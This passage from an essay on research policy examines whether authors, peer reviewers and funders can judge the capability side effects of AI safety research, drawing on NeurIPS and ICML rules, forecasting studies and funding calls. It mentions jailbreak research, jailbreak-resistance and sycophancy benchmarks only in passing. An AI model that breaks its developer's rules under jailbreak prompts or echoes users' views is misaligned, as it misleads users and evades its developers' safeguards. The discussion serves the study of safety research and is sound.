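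Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 30% of the statements discussed efficiency, 15.3% generalizability and 12.7% accuracy, mostly as benefits. Under Question 12 on the x-risk sheet, much of this would count as evidence of a capability side effect. The authors were open about these effects, since most of them were doing ordinary machine-learning research, where faster and more accurate models are the goal. A few did connect efficiency with harms such as the loss of privacy. But an author who sees greater capability as a benefit is unlikely to list it when asked generally for negative consequences. If asked specifically about efficiency, the invented group would report its 5% whether or not it thought that was harmful.

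The authors also had little reason to make an effort. The conference required a statement but set no standard for its quality. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author could reasonably conclude that being candid might hurt the paper's chances and would not improve them. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, the great majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. The exercise did have some value, as some supporters of the requirement said that the thinking involved was the most useful part, and 16% of respondents had sought outside help.

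The separate statement was compulsory for only one year. For 2021 the organisers replaced it with a checklist, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One item was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. That discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page for it and other new requirements, but Ashurst and colleagues note that authors could fill the page with something else.

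This was a first attempt that gave authors little guidance, and few of the papers were about AI safety. It is better evidence of how authors answer a vague question, with no reward for answering well, than of how safety researchers would answer a precise one.

### Motivated reasoning and inside knowledge

Safety researchers are probably quicker than the average NeurIPS author to see a capability gain as a possible harm, but they also have more to lose by admitting to one. Their careers depend on publishing, and the safety label earns them respect from colleagues and employers. Ticking question 12 casts doubt on that label. Many authors also have an employer's interests to consider, since about a third of the NeurIPS 2020 papers had both university and industry affiliations.

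Motivated reasoning is the tendency to find arguments for the conclusion one prefers, and it doesn't require dishonesty. The invented group might neglect to check whether its saving is greater in a larger model. It might attribute the 5% to chance after two runs, or decide that "efficiency" on the sheet must mean something more dramatic. Each choice is defensible and helps to clear the paper.

Published self-assessments would be too favourable even if every author were free of this tendency. Suppose ten groups consider the same safety project, and each makes an honest but imprecise estimate of how much it would advance capabilities. The groups with high estimates drop the idea, and the group with the lowest estimate goes ahead. Readers then see only the most optimistic of the ten estimates.

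For these reasons, a concession should usually change a reader's estimate more than a denial. In an invented example, 10 of 100 safety papers have a notable side effect. Each of those 10 has a 30% chance of containing a concession, and each of the other 90 has a 5% chance of containing a mistaken one. On average, 3 papers with a side effect and 4.5 without one will contain a concession. A concession therefore raises the probability of a side effect from 10% to 3/7.5, or 40%, while a denial lowers it only to 7/92.5, or about 7.6%.

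Authors can reply that they know best what they left out and what else their method could do. The completed sheets partly support this. Few people reading a paper about moral behaviour in adventure games would have looked for a faster way to run GPT-2, and nobody outside the team could have known that Fluri and colleagues had removed anything. The invented group may have an unpublished version of its method that saves 12% but makes the units harder to read. If a conflict of interest kept authors from giving evidence, nobody else could supply that information.

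Authors can list the uses they tried or thought of, but they have no special insight into the uses other readers will find. Authors who have spent two years making a model's units readable may even be slower than a newcomer to spot a new use.

### What a forced ranking draws out

An experiment at ICML 2023, another leading machine-learning conference, suggests that authors have useful knowledge about their own papers that review scores don't capture (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*). The researchers asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers from best to worst. The 1,342 authors who replied ranked 2,592 submissions, and the researchers later found citation data for 1,527 of these, or 59%.

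Among accepted papers, those that authors had ranked first averaged 27.4 citations, and those ranked last averaged 13.8. When the team split the accepted papers by review score instead, the differences in citations were not statistically significant. That comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewers, because they had already screened the accepted papers, which therefore probably differed less in score than the full set of submissions.

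If the conference had asked authors whether each paper was good, nearly all of them would have said yes, and the answers would have been worthless. In a ranking, only one paper can come first, and an author with four papers has to choose among 24 possible orders. The author also doesn't have to decide how good a paper must be to count as "good", a threshold that differs from person to person.

Declarations about side effects have both of these weaknesses. In the Jiminy Cricket sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika had to decide whether a small speed-up justified a tick, and they decided it didn't. If they had instead ranked their papers by likely contribution to capabilities, they would have had to place Jiminy Cricket somewhere, however small they thought its effect was.

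The experiment doesn't show that authors can foresee capability gains. Citations measure attention, and a popular safety benchmark can be cited hundreds of times without making any model more capable. The experiment also compared only papers by the same author, so it shows that an author's first choice tends to do better than their last, but not how different authors' first choices compare. Some authors may have increased citations to their favourites by giving more talks about them. The team also had a conflict of interest, since one of its members, Weijie Su, had earlier proposed that conferences use such rankings in peer review.

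### Ranking papers by side effect

Authors could rank their own safety papers by how much each would likely help someone build a more capable model. If a group had six papers, an outsider could use the ranking to decide which to examine first. This would not work for an author with only one paper, and the top-ranked paper might still be harmless. Authors might also get the order wrong. They receive regular feedback on the quality of their work from reviews and citations, but hardly any on whether it advances capabilities, because frontier developers rarely reveal which methods they adopt.

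A harder problem is whether they would rank honestly. Su's proposal, called the Isotonic Mechanism, gives authors a reason to be truthful about quality. The conference takes the reviewers' scores y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, numbered in the author's order from best to worst, and replaces them with the closest scores that agree with that order. In other words, it chooses r₁, r₂, …, rₙ to minimise

Σ(yᵢ − rᵢ)², subject to r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ.

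The calculation leaves the reviewers' scores unchanged if they agree with the author's ranking, and averages the scores that conflict with it. Suppose reviewers give an author's two papers 8 and 2, and the conference accepts papers scoring above 6. If the author ranks them truthfully, the scores stay at 8 and 2, and the conference accepts one paper. Reversing the ranking would change both scores to 5, so the conference would accept neither.

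The same arithmetic rewards lying when the scores measure side effects. Suppose the 8 and the 2 are reviewers' scores for likely side effects, and the conference flags any paper scoring above 6. A truthful author has one paper flagged. If the author reverses the order, both scores again become 5 and neither paper is flagged.

The two cases differ because authors want different things from their scores. Su's proof assumes that each extra point is worth at least as much to the author as the one before it, so one excellent paper and one poor paper are worth at least as much as two middling ones. This assumption can fail even for quality scores. If two papers score 9 and 4, the false ranking changes both scores to 6.5, and both papers are accepted. With side-effect scores, an author who fears a penalty will often have the opposite preference to the one the proof assumes, and would rather have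 two middling scores than one alarming score.

The authors at ICML had no penalty to fear, because the conference did not use their rankings to decide which papers to accept. In a similar first trial for side effects, an independent researcher could ask authors to confidentially rank their own public safety papers by side effect, and later compare the rankings with the results of scale tests. This could show whether authors know which of their papers has the largest side effect, but they might answer differently if the rankings had consequences. For example, if the top paper on each list got extra scrutiny, authors would have good reason to list first the paper that could best withstand it.

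## Peer reviewers

Suppose the university group submits its interpretability paper to NeurIPS. Its reviewers took no part in the work, and their careers don't depend on the paper's reputation as safety research, so the main reason for distrusting authors doesn't apply to them. But reviewers see only what the authors chose to submit, and most know no more than the authors about what frontier developers use.

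### From submission to verdict

Su and colleagues report that NeurIPS submissions grew from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025. They say this growth has led AI conferences to rely on graduate students and even undergraduates as reviewers, many of whom have never published at these venues. ICML (2026) requires many authors to review other people's submissions, a system called "reciprocal reviewing". The reviewer of a new method for training language models may therefore be a student who has only trained small ones.

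Reviewers bid on the papers they want to read, and the conference assigns several reviewers to each paper. An area chair leads their discussion and makes the initial decision with a more senior chair. Reviewers don't know who wrote the paper and aren't allowed to try to find out.

The paper is often public before reviewers judge it. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) allows authors to post a preprint under their own names and tells reviewers not to look for it. Rejection can therefore deny the group credit but can't keep the saving from developers, since even a group that held its paper back can post it after the rejection.

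Anonymity also prevents reviewers from seeing who employs the authors, and a denial of side effects is less convincing from an author who works for a frontier developer. NeurIPS requires a statement of funding and competing interests only in the final version of an accepted paper, after the reviewers have finished.

### What the conferences ask

NeurIPS reviewers score a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. They count greater capability only as a merit. In its guidance on originality, NeurIPS tells reviewers that work showing "improved efficiency" can be as valuable as an entirely new method. For significance, ICML asks reviewers whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning". The 5% saving would count in the group's favor at either conference.

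Both conferences also ask reviewers whether the authors have adequately discussed negative effects on society, and both say that authors should be rewarded for candour. But their guidance lets authors leave out much of what a judge of side effects would want to know. In its mandatory author checklist, NeurIPS tells authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application, but says they need not mention, for example, that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster. The invented group's method is a general way to train language models for less, so the group could plausibly claim the same exemption. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors likewise may not have to address risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in unforeseeable or speculative ways.

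These exemptions cover the kind of work most likely to raise general capabilities, but there is a sensible reason for them. If everyone who made training cheaper had to write a paragraph about deepfakes, the paragraphs would all be much the same, and judging by the broader impact statements of 2020, few authors would put much effort into them.

Neither NeurIPS nor ICML asks about capability side effects in its 2026 review form or ethics rules. The NeurIPS code of ethics covers safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias. Its safety item comes closest, since under it researchers should consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could harm people, including through "side effects". A reviewer who thinks that cheaper training brings dangerous systems closer could flag the invented paper under "safety and security". But the code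 has no instruction to treat a general capability gain as a safety concern, and most reviewers would probably not think to do so. The environmental item, which mentions greenhouse gases, might even count in the paper's favour. ICML's categories for ethics flags include privacy, fairness, legal compliance and harmful applications.

If a reviewer did flag the paper, it would go to ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) asks each of these volunteers to review up to five papers, mostly within two weeks in July. They comment on risks and suggest ways to reduce them, but they can't reject a paper. The program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, but do so only in rare cases of gross violation. The invented group would most likely be asked to add a paragraph.

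Reviewers who take side effects seriously face another difficulty, because NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. A reviewer who explains how a developer could turn the group's charts into a larger saving has given that advice to every developer. An ethics review, however, stays private unless the paper is accepted and its authors decide to release it.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers judge the quality of papers all the time, and NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently they do it. In 2014 the organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the experiment and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues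 (2023) found disagreement on 23% of the papers, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

Conferences reject most papers, and committees easily agree on many of those, so the 23% figure understates how much committees disagree about which papers to accept. Suppose each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 23. About half of the disagreements will be papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected, which is 11 or 12 of the first committee's 23 acceptances. Su and colleagues likewise summarise the 2021 result by saying that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or about 35%, so the real committees did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

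Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how many citations the 2014 papers received over the next seven years. Among accepted papers, review scores had no correlation with citations. Among rejected papers, many of which later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. In the ICML 2023 data, review scores also did not significantly predict citations. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, seven had been rejected or withdrawn. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, had a score of 5 out of 10.

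Citations are a poor measure of capability gains, as popular safety benchmarks show. The experiments are more useful as evidence of the limits of reviewers' judgement, even in a task they have practised. Reviewers have instructions, examples and years of habit to help them judge quality, but none of these for judging side effects. On the other hand, reviewers have different tastes in papers, and Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half of the variation in quality scores to subjective opinion. Reviewers might agree more often on a narrower question, such as whether a method makes training cheaper in the paper's own experiments.

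### Predicting which idea works

Nobody has run, or at least published, the experiment that would show whether a saving survives at frontier scale. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that compared optimizers) is the closest test of how well experts predict the results of such experiments. The researchers gave people and language models descriptions of two competing research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. For example, the two ideas might be ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, and the correct answer would be the one that succeeded more often.

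The team took each pair of ideas from a single conference paper that compared them, so that differences between laboratories wouldn't distort the result. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks, of which there were at least three. The team left all results out of the descriptions of the ideas. Human checkers corrected or removed faulty examples, which left 1,585 pairs for testing. At least one idea in each pair dated from after June 2024, when the training data of the team's main model ended.

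For the human comparison, the team recruited 25 language processing researchers, five for each of five topics: long texts, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficient models. On average they had written 18.6 papers, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each prediction. Their majority verdict was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

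Wen and colleagues also calculated the score using only the most accurate expert on each topic, which gave 60%. They call this a ceiling, but it is not evidence of skill, because they chose the best experts after seeing the answers. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the highest score would average about 69%.

The experts didn't agree with one another much either. An individual's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS 2021. But the majority includes the individual's own vote, so even five people tossing coins would each match it 11/16 of the time, or about 69%.

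The team's own system did better. It searched for related papers from before June 2024, summarised them, and passed the summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the experts. That difference is suggestive but not conclusive with so few pairs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system. The system's score of 77% on all 1,585 pairs is a much more precise estimate, but no people attempted the full set.

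Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026) that a much smaller model can learn a similar task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results on a benchmark, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. The table shows the main results of both studies.

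| Judge | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 language-processing pairs | 48.9% |
| Wen and colleagues' system | The same 45 pairs | 64.4% |
| Wen and colleagues' system | All 1,585 test pairs | 77.0% |
| Wen and colleagues' system | 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 63.6% |
| Mule and colleagues' small model | 869 leaderboard pairs | 77.1% |
| GPT-5, without extra training | The same 869 pairs | 61.1% |
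| Mule and colleagues' best version | 705 pairs from other fields | 49.1% |
| Mule and colleagues' best version | Wen and colleagues' test pairs | 67.5% |

Both teams scored the models more strictly than the people. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed the second time, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would score only about 25%, as Mule and colleagues point out, while one that guessed once and chose the same idea again would score 50%. The scores of GPT-4.1 and other untrained models may therefore reflect some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe those scores as no better than random guessing.

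Much of what the small model learned was specific to language processing. Its accuracy on leaderboards in that field was 77.1%, but on subjects such as speech synthesis and molecular properties even the best trained version reached only 49.1%, close to GPT-5's 46%. That version also did best on Wen and colleagues' pairs, but its written reasons were often superficial. It would prefer an idea for being "more recent" when neither description gave a date, an explanation that an area chair could not use to check the verdict.

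The 5% saving would also be harder to predict than most of the test cases. Mule and colleagues grouped their pairs by how far apart the two results were. In the closest group, the results differed by about one standard deviation of all the leaderboard scores, and the model got 71% of the pairs right, compared with 86% in the next group. The team left out closer pairs, and a 5% difference might well fall in that excluded range.

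### From descriptions to side effects

The experts predicted which of two methods would do better at the task both were designed for. Neither study asked anyone to predict whether a method designed for one purpose would also improve general capabilities, which could be easier or harder to predict.

The experts also had less to go on than a conference reviewer. Someone who reviews the invented paper can read the measured 5%, examine the graphs and question the baseline, and will usually spend far longer than nine minutes. So the experts' poor score is weak evidence of how well reviewers can judge the paper's own results. It is stronger evidence about the later steps, in which reviewers have to predict whether the saving survives on a model a thousand times larger and whether anyone adopts it. For those predictions, they have only a description of the method and their sense of what tends to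 work. When 25 active researchers relied on that sense to predict experiments of ordinary size in their own specialities, they did no better than chance.

A trained model might help, and NeurIPS is running an experiment in 2026 that lets reviewers use an approved language model on some papers. But both teams took their correct answers from published results, many of which would not replicate in another laboratory's code. To predict side effects at frontier scale, a model would need examples of what happened when developers tried such methods on their largest models. Those examples are private, so a developer could train such a model much more easily than a conference could.

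### What reviewers stand to gain

A reviewer gains little from clearing the invented paper and loses little by flagging it. This is an advantage over the authors, but it also gives the reviewer little reason to work hard. NeurIPS threatens to reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers. *AI's latest casualty*, a forum post about peer review, quotes figures from ICML 2026, which caught 506 reviewers using language models against the rules, 51 of them in more than half of their reviews. A hurried reviewer will skip optional work such as a careful search for unintended uses of a paper's ideas.

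A reviewer's taste in papers may matter more than any personal stake. Su and colleagues say that junior reviewers often focus on small accuracy gains, such as a rise from 91% to 92% on a benchmark. Suppose the invented group mentions its 5% saving only in an appendix, and a reviewer complains that readable units have no clear practical benefit. The group's easiest reply is to move the saving to the abstract. The review would then have made the side effect more visible to developers, even though everyone followed the rules.

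Some reviewers do have a stake. Authors make up much of the reviewer pool, and many authors have ties to companies. One of the 2026 ethics review chairs works at Microsoft and the other at Intel. The NeurIPS conflict-of-interest rules cover a shared employer within the past three years, family and close friends, doctoral supervisors and students, and recent co-authors. They do not list competition with the authors or employment at a company that could profit from the method. Reviewers decide for themselves whether to declare other serious conflicts.

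An employee of a frontier developer could therefore review the invented paper, and might be the only reviewer who knows whether the method is new. If her company already uses the method, she probably couldn't say so, because that would reveal a trade secret and the review might become public. She also couldn't ask a colleague who once tried something similar, because NeurIPS forbids reviewers to discuss a submission with anyone outside the process. Her knowledge might still affect her score, but the area chair would see only a remark that the idea seems incremental.

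A rival interpretability group may want the paper to fail, but at present it would gain nothing by exaggerating the side effect, since greater efficiency counts in the paper's favour. If conferences began to mark papers down for side effects, exaggerating them would help the group get the paper rejected. Anonymity would only partly prevent this, because specialists can often guess who wrote a paper.

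### Several readers and a right to ask

The advantage of having several reviewers depends on what they are looking for. Only one reviewer has to notice that the group's charts suggest a better order for training data. If each of four has a 30% chance of noticing, and they read independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. To forecast what happens at frontier scale, however, the reviewers have to combine their opinions. If five people are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 68% of the time, but if each is right only 50% of the time, so is the majority. Wen and colleagues' experts did no better than chance, so a vote would not have helped them, and reviewers who all lack knowledge of frontier training are in much the same position.

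Unlike ordinary readers, reviewers can also ask questions that authors have to answer if they want their paper accepted. NeurIPS invites each reviewer to ask the authors three to five questions and to say which answers would change the score. Authors can include new results in their replies. A reviewer could therefore ask the invented group for both halves of the two-step test: how much more readable the units are, and how accurate the two models are given the same amount of computing. Under the existing rules, the area chair could make the answers a condition of acceptance.

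Reviewers can reasonably request only a limited amount of extra work. NeurIPS reminds them that authors may not have the computing for large experiments at short notice, and it tells area chairs to steer authors away from unreasonable demands. Training each of the two small models three more times would take six runs, or $6,000 if each run costs $1,000. A university group might manage that within the response period, but it could not run a scale test on a model anywhere near the frontier.

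Even the small experiment could change the verdict considerably, mostly by ruling out a side effect. In the earlier calculation, confirming the saving in the small model barely raised the probability of cheaper frontier training. But if the saving disappears against a properly tuned baseline, so does the direct route to cheaper training, and a reviewer can establish that without knowing anything about frontier systems.

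## Funders

The university group applies for a grant two years before it submits its interpretability paper. The funder reads a plan for making a model's internal units readable, a budget and a list of the applicants' earlier papers. Nobody has trained the altered model yet, so the funder can't check whether the method raises capability in the group's own experiments, which is the easiest part of the verdict.

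But the funder can still decline the proposal, or pay for measurements that a peer reviewer could only request. The $6,000 for six extra training runs would be only 2% of a $300,000 grant. The funder could also pay for a modest scale test, and withhold the second year's money until the group reports how accurate the two models are with equal computing. It could ask to hear about any saving above 3% before the group posts a preprint, although many universities refuse grants that let a sponsor delay publication.

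A refusal doesn't necessarily end a project, because the group can apply elsewhere. But a funder that turns down a harmless project won't learn of its mistake, because nobody runs the experiments that would have shown the project to be harmless. If the funder instead approves a project and misses the side effect, the 5% may turn up in a progress report.

### The National Science Foundation's scope clause

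The US National Science Foundation tried to keep one kind of capability work out of *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme that offered $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. The agency's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the planned total.

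The call ruled out projects that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy. Readers disagreed about how much this excludes. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post announcing the programme, described research with high capability side effects as "explicitly out of scope". One reader replied that the clause excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. On that reading, researchers could still get money to improve a model's situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and what is happening around it), or to study models in ways that help capabilities more than safety.

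The reply fits the wording better. The clause concerns how a project makes systems safer, not the size of any side effect. A team that wants to detect anomalies by building a more accurate image classifier would fail. The invented group would pass even if it expected to cut training costs by 50%, because readable units make a model easier to inspect whether or not those costs fall. The clause resembles question 14 on the x-risk sheet, which asks whether safety advances along with, or because of, other capabilities, but the agency excluded only the "because of" case.

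The rest of the call also supports the narrow reading. It covers research that reverse-engineers models and research that improves performance by directly adapting a system's internal logic. Applicants are asked for general methods that apply to state-of-the-art systems, with attention to scalability, so any side effects are more likely to persist at frontier scale. The agency's standard criteria list "increased economic competitiveness of the United States" as a benefit to society, so an applicant who foresaw cheaper training could have counted it in the proposal's favour.

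A narrow clause still has the practical advantage that reviewers can apply it using only the applicants' explanation of why the project would improve safety, without forecasting results.

The agency could easily have required a section on capability side effects. It already required every proposal to have four labelled sections, on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and validation, and it returned without review any proposal that lacked one. Grantees also had to file annual reports or face delays to future funding, and the agency could have required a capability measurement in those reports.

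The first year's $10.9 million went to only 11 projects, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory, whose members won two of the awards. The National Science Foundation reports that Harvard researchers planned to develop checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT in another of the projects. That work sounds unlikely to speed up training, but the invented group's proposal would also sound unlikely to do so.

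### Capability gains in later calls

Later funding calls treat capability gains in different ways, sometimes within a single call. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas. Open Philanthropy's companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives the criteria for each area.

For research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules), Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It excluded mistakes because it expects them to disappear as developers make models more capable. This exclusion steers applicants away from some of the same work as the National Science Foundation's clause does, but Open Philanthropy's reason is that the work is unnecessary.

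Elsewhere in the guide, Open Philanthropy welcomes a capability gain. One of its favourite topics includes using knowledge of a model's internals to get the best possible performance from the model during safety evaluations. Open Philanthropy notes that strong versions of this could amount to "capability augmentation", for example by removing parts of the model that only add noise. Evaluators need such methods to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but a developer could use them to improve a product.

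Another area covers small models that do most of their reasoning in readable text. Applicants must go "beyond the commercial frontier", meaning further than companies already have reason to go. This keeps the funder from paying for work that would happen anyway, but it also favours methods that developers don't have, so any side effect is more likely to be new to them. Applicants must also widen the gap between a model's performance with and without written reasoning. They could do this by making the model worse without it or better with it, and only the second would advance capabilities.

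The invented project belongs under "more transparent architectures". Open Philanthropy requires applicants in this category to test whether the new model is easier to interpret, and would like them to analyse how much harder it is to reach frontier capabilities with the new design than with the usual one. The aim is presumably to learn how much transparency hinders capabilities, but the same analysis would reveal that the invented group's method makes training cheaper. Together the two requests come close to the two-step test, although the second is optional.

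Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, which closed in April 2025, funded difficult tests of what AI agents can do, including cyberattacks and AI research itself. Such tests can warn of danger, but they also give developers a target to train towards. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general skills such as coding, and this preference probably reduces the risk of advancing capabilities. It helps least with tests of AI research, since a developer that improves its models' scores on them may also get better at building AI.

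Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026, acknowledges that the grants might accelerate AI capabilities, for instance by generating useful training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. Coefficient Giving expected the net effect to be positive because the budget was modest, at $8–10 million, the projects would build applications instead of improving the underlying models, and the work would tend to make models more transparent, better calibrated and more truthful. It also tried to define the scope to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

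The second reason is the most convincing. A small budget limits how much training data grantees can produce, but does little to limit how valuable an idea might be. The third reason is about benefits. Forecasting skill also seems to rise with general capability, since a chart in the call shows that models trained with more computing forecast better. Coefficient Giving made this judgement once, for the whole call. Its two main criteria for individual proposals were the chance of success and the impact on important decisions, so an unusually risky project would not necessarily have stood out.

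| Call | Subject | Treatment of capability gains |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, 2023 | Safe learning systems | Excludes safety gained mainly through standard performance |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Technical safety research | Excludes some failures that general progress should fix, and welcomes some gains |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Capability evaluations | Prefers tests of specific dangers to tests of general skills |
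| Coefficient Giving, closed 2026 | Forecasting and reasoning | Names acceleration as a risk and explains why it is acceptable |

### Measuring a benchmark's correlation with capabilities

A funder who wants a number to go with such judgements could borrow one from *Safetywashing*. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as maths problems and medical questions. They put the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weights w for which the weighted sum of scores varies most between models. Model i's capabilities score is

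cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' order on capabilities with their order on safety, using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If five models come in the same order except that two neighbours swap places, Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

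Ren and colleagues report their results as percentages and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table gives some of the results. Every benchmark in it is scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 88.8% |
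| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to echoing the user's views | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

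The high correlations are more certain than the low ones. With 26 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 91% for TruthfulQA but −6% to 64% for Discrim-Eval, so Discrim-Eval's true correlation could be well above the cutoff. The true uncertainty is probably greater because several of the models come from the same families.

Ren and colleagues also set out the usual verbal arguments for and against several research areas, and found them a poor guide to which benchmarks correlate with capabilities. For example, people defend testing models on adversarially altered text and on jailbreaks for similar reasons, yet two of the three older text benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities and all three jailbreak benchmarks correlated negatively. This should worry grantmakers, who have little except verbal arguments by which to judge a proposal.

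Ren and colleagues also argue that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work because it appeals to grantmakers. They don't count such applications, and their correlations can't show how many there are. The incentive is still plausible, much like the pressure on authors to defend the safety label when they publish. An applicant who wants to raise a model's MT-Bench score can truthfully call the project "alignment with human preferences".

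A funder could ask applicants which benchmark they plan to improve and look up how strongly it correlates with capabilities scores. If the correlation is high, the funder could request a different measure or count only the part of the gain that greater capability doesn't explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra point of capabilities score usually comes with four extra points on a truthfulness benchmark. If a grantee's method raises the capabilities score by one point and truthfulness by five, only one point of the truthfulness gain can be credited to safety. For grants that create new benchmarks, the funder could require grantees to publish the correlation, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

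But the correlation describes how a benchmark behaves across many models, and a paper usually changes one model. The Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows the difference. If c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The first term of the Brier score measures miscalibration, and the second becomes small when the model is highly accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term had a 20.1% correlation. But Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model. A paper could therefore improve a measure that correlates highly with accuracy without advancing capabilities.

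Conversely, a score for readable units might not correlate with capabilities across existing models, and the invented paper would still make training 5% cheaper. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research because it lacked well-established benchmarks. A funder considering the invented group's proposal would therefore have no correlation to look up, and would need the two-step test once results existed.

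### Few grantmakers and borrowed expertise

Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026, and estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. If grants averaged $1 million, the grantmaker would make about 30 of them and have about seven working days to assess each one's people, plan, budget and side effects. The organisation has hired some of its grantmakers straight from university, and they are unlikely to have trained a very large model.

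First-stage applications leave little room for technical detail. In its 2025 technical safety call, Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest and aimed to answer within two weeks. Applicants who passed that stage sent in a fuller plan, and larger grants involved further discussion. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its choice of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew, and warned that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals" on transparent architectures.

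Funders therefore rely on advisers. The National Science Foundation usually sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts and tries to exclude those with conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy consulted technical advisers when drawing up its 2025 research areas. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's description of a training placement with the grantmaker's technical safety team, lists possible tasks that include processing incoming proposals and drafting a section of a future call for proposals. The trainee would gather opinions for that section from many outsiders.

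The people who know a specialised field well enough to advise on it often work in it. Coefficient Giving thanks Ezra Karger for discussions about its forecasting call, and the call's chart of forecasting skill comes from a paper on which he is lead author. This is normal and openly acknowledged, and a call written without such people would probably be worse. But advisers from the applicants' own field share its enthusiasms, and may not want to tell a funder that their field's work speeds up AI. Even disinterested experts may be unable to tell which proposals will work, since active researchers did no better than chance at predicting which of two published ideas had worked better.

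An adviser who works for a frontier developer could offer private knowledge, such as whether a paper's method is new, but she would be no freer to explain her verdict than a peer reviewer from the same company.

Funders see some things that other outsiders don't. A large funder receives reports from dozens of research groups, including groups whose projects failed and never led to a paper. If three grantees tried to make units readable and all noticed that training became cheaper, their funder might be the first to see the pattern.

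That advantage is harder to use impartially when the grantmaker thought of the project. Coefficient Giving increasingly identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits someone to lead it. A grantmaker who has spent months on this has a stake in the project's success, like an author, and may be slow to notice a side effect.

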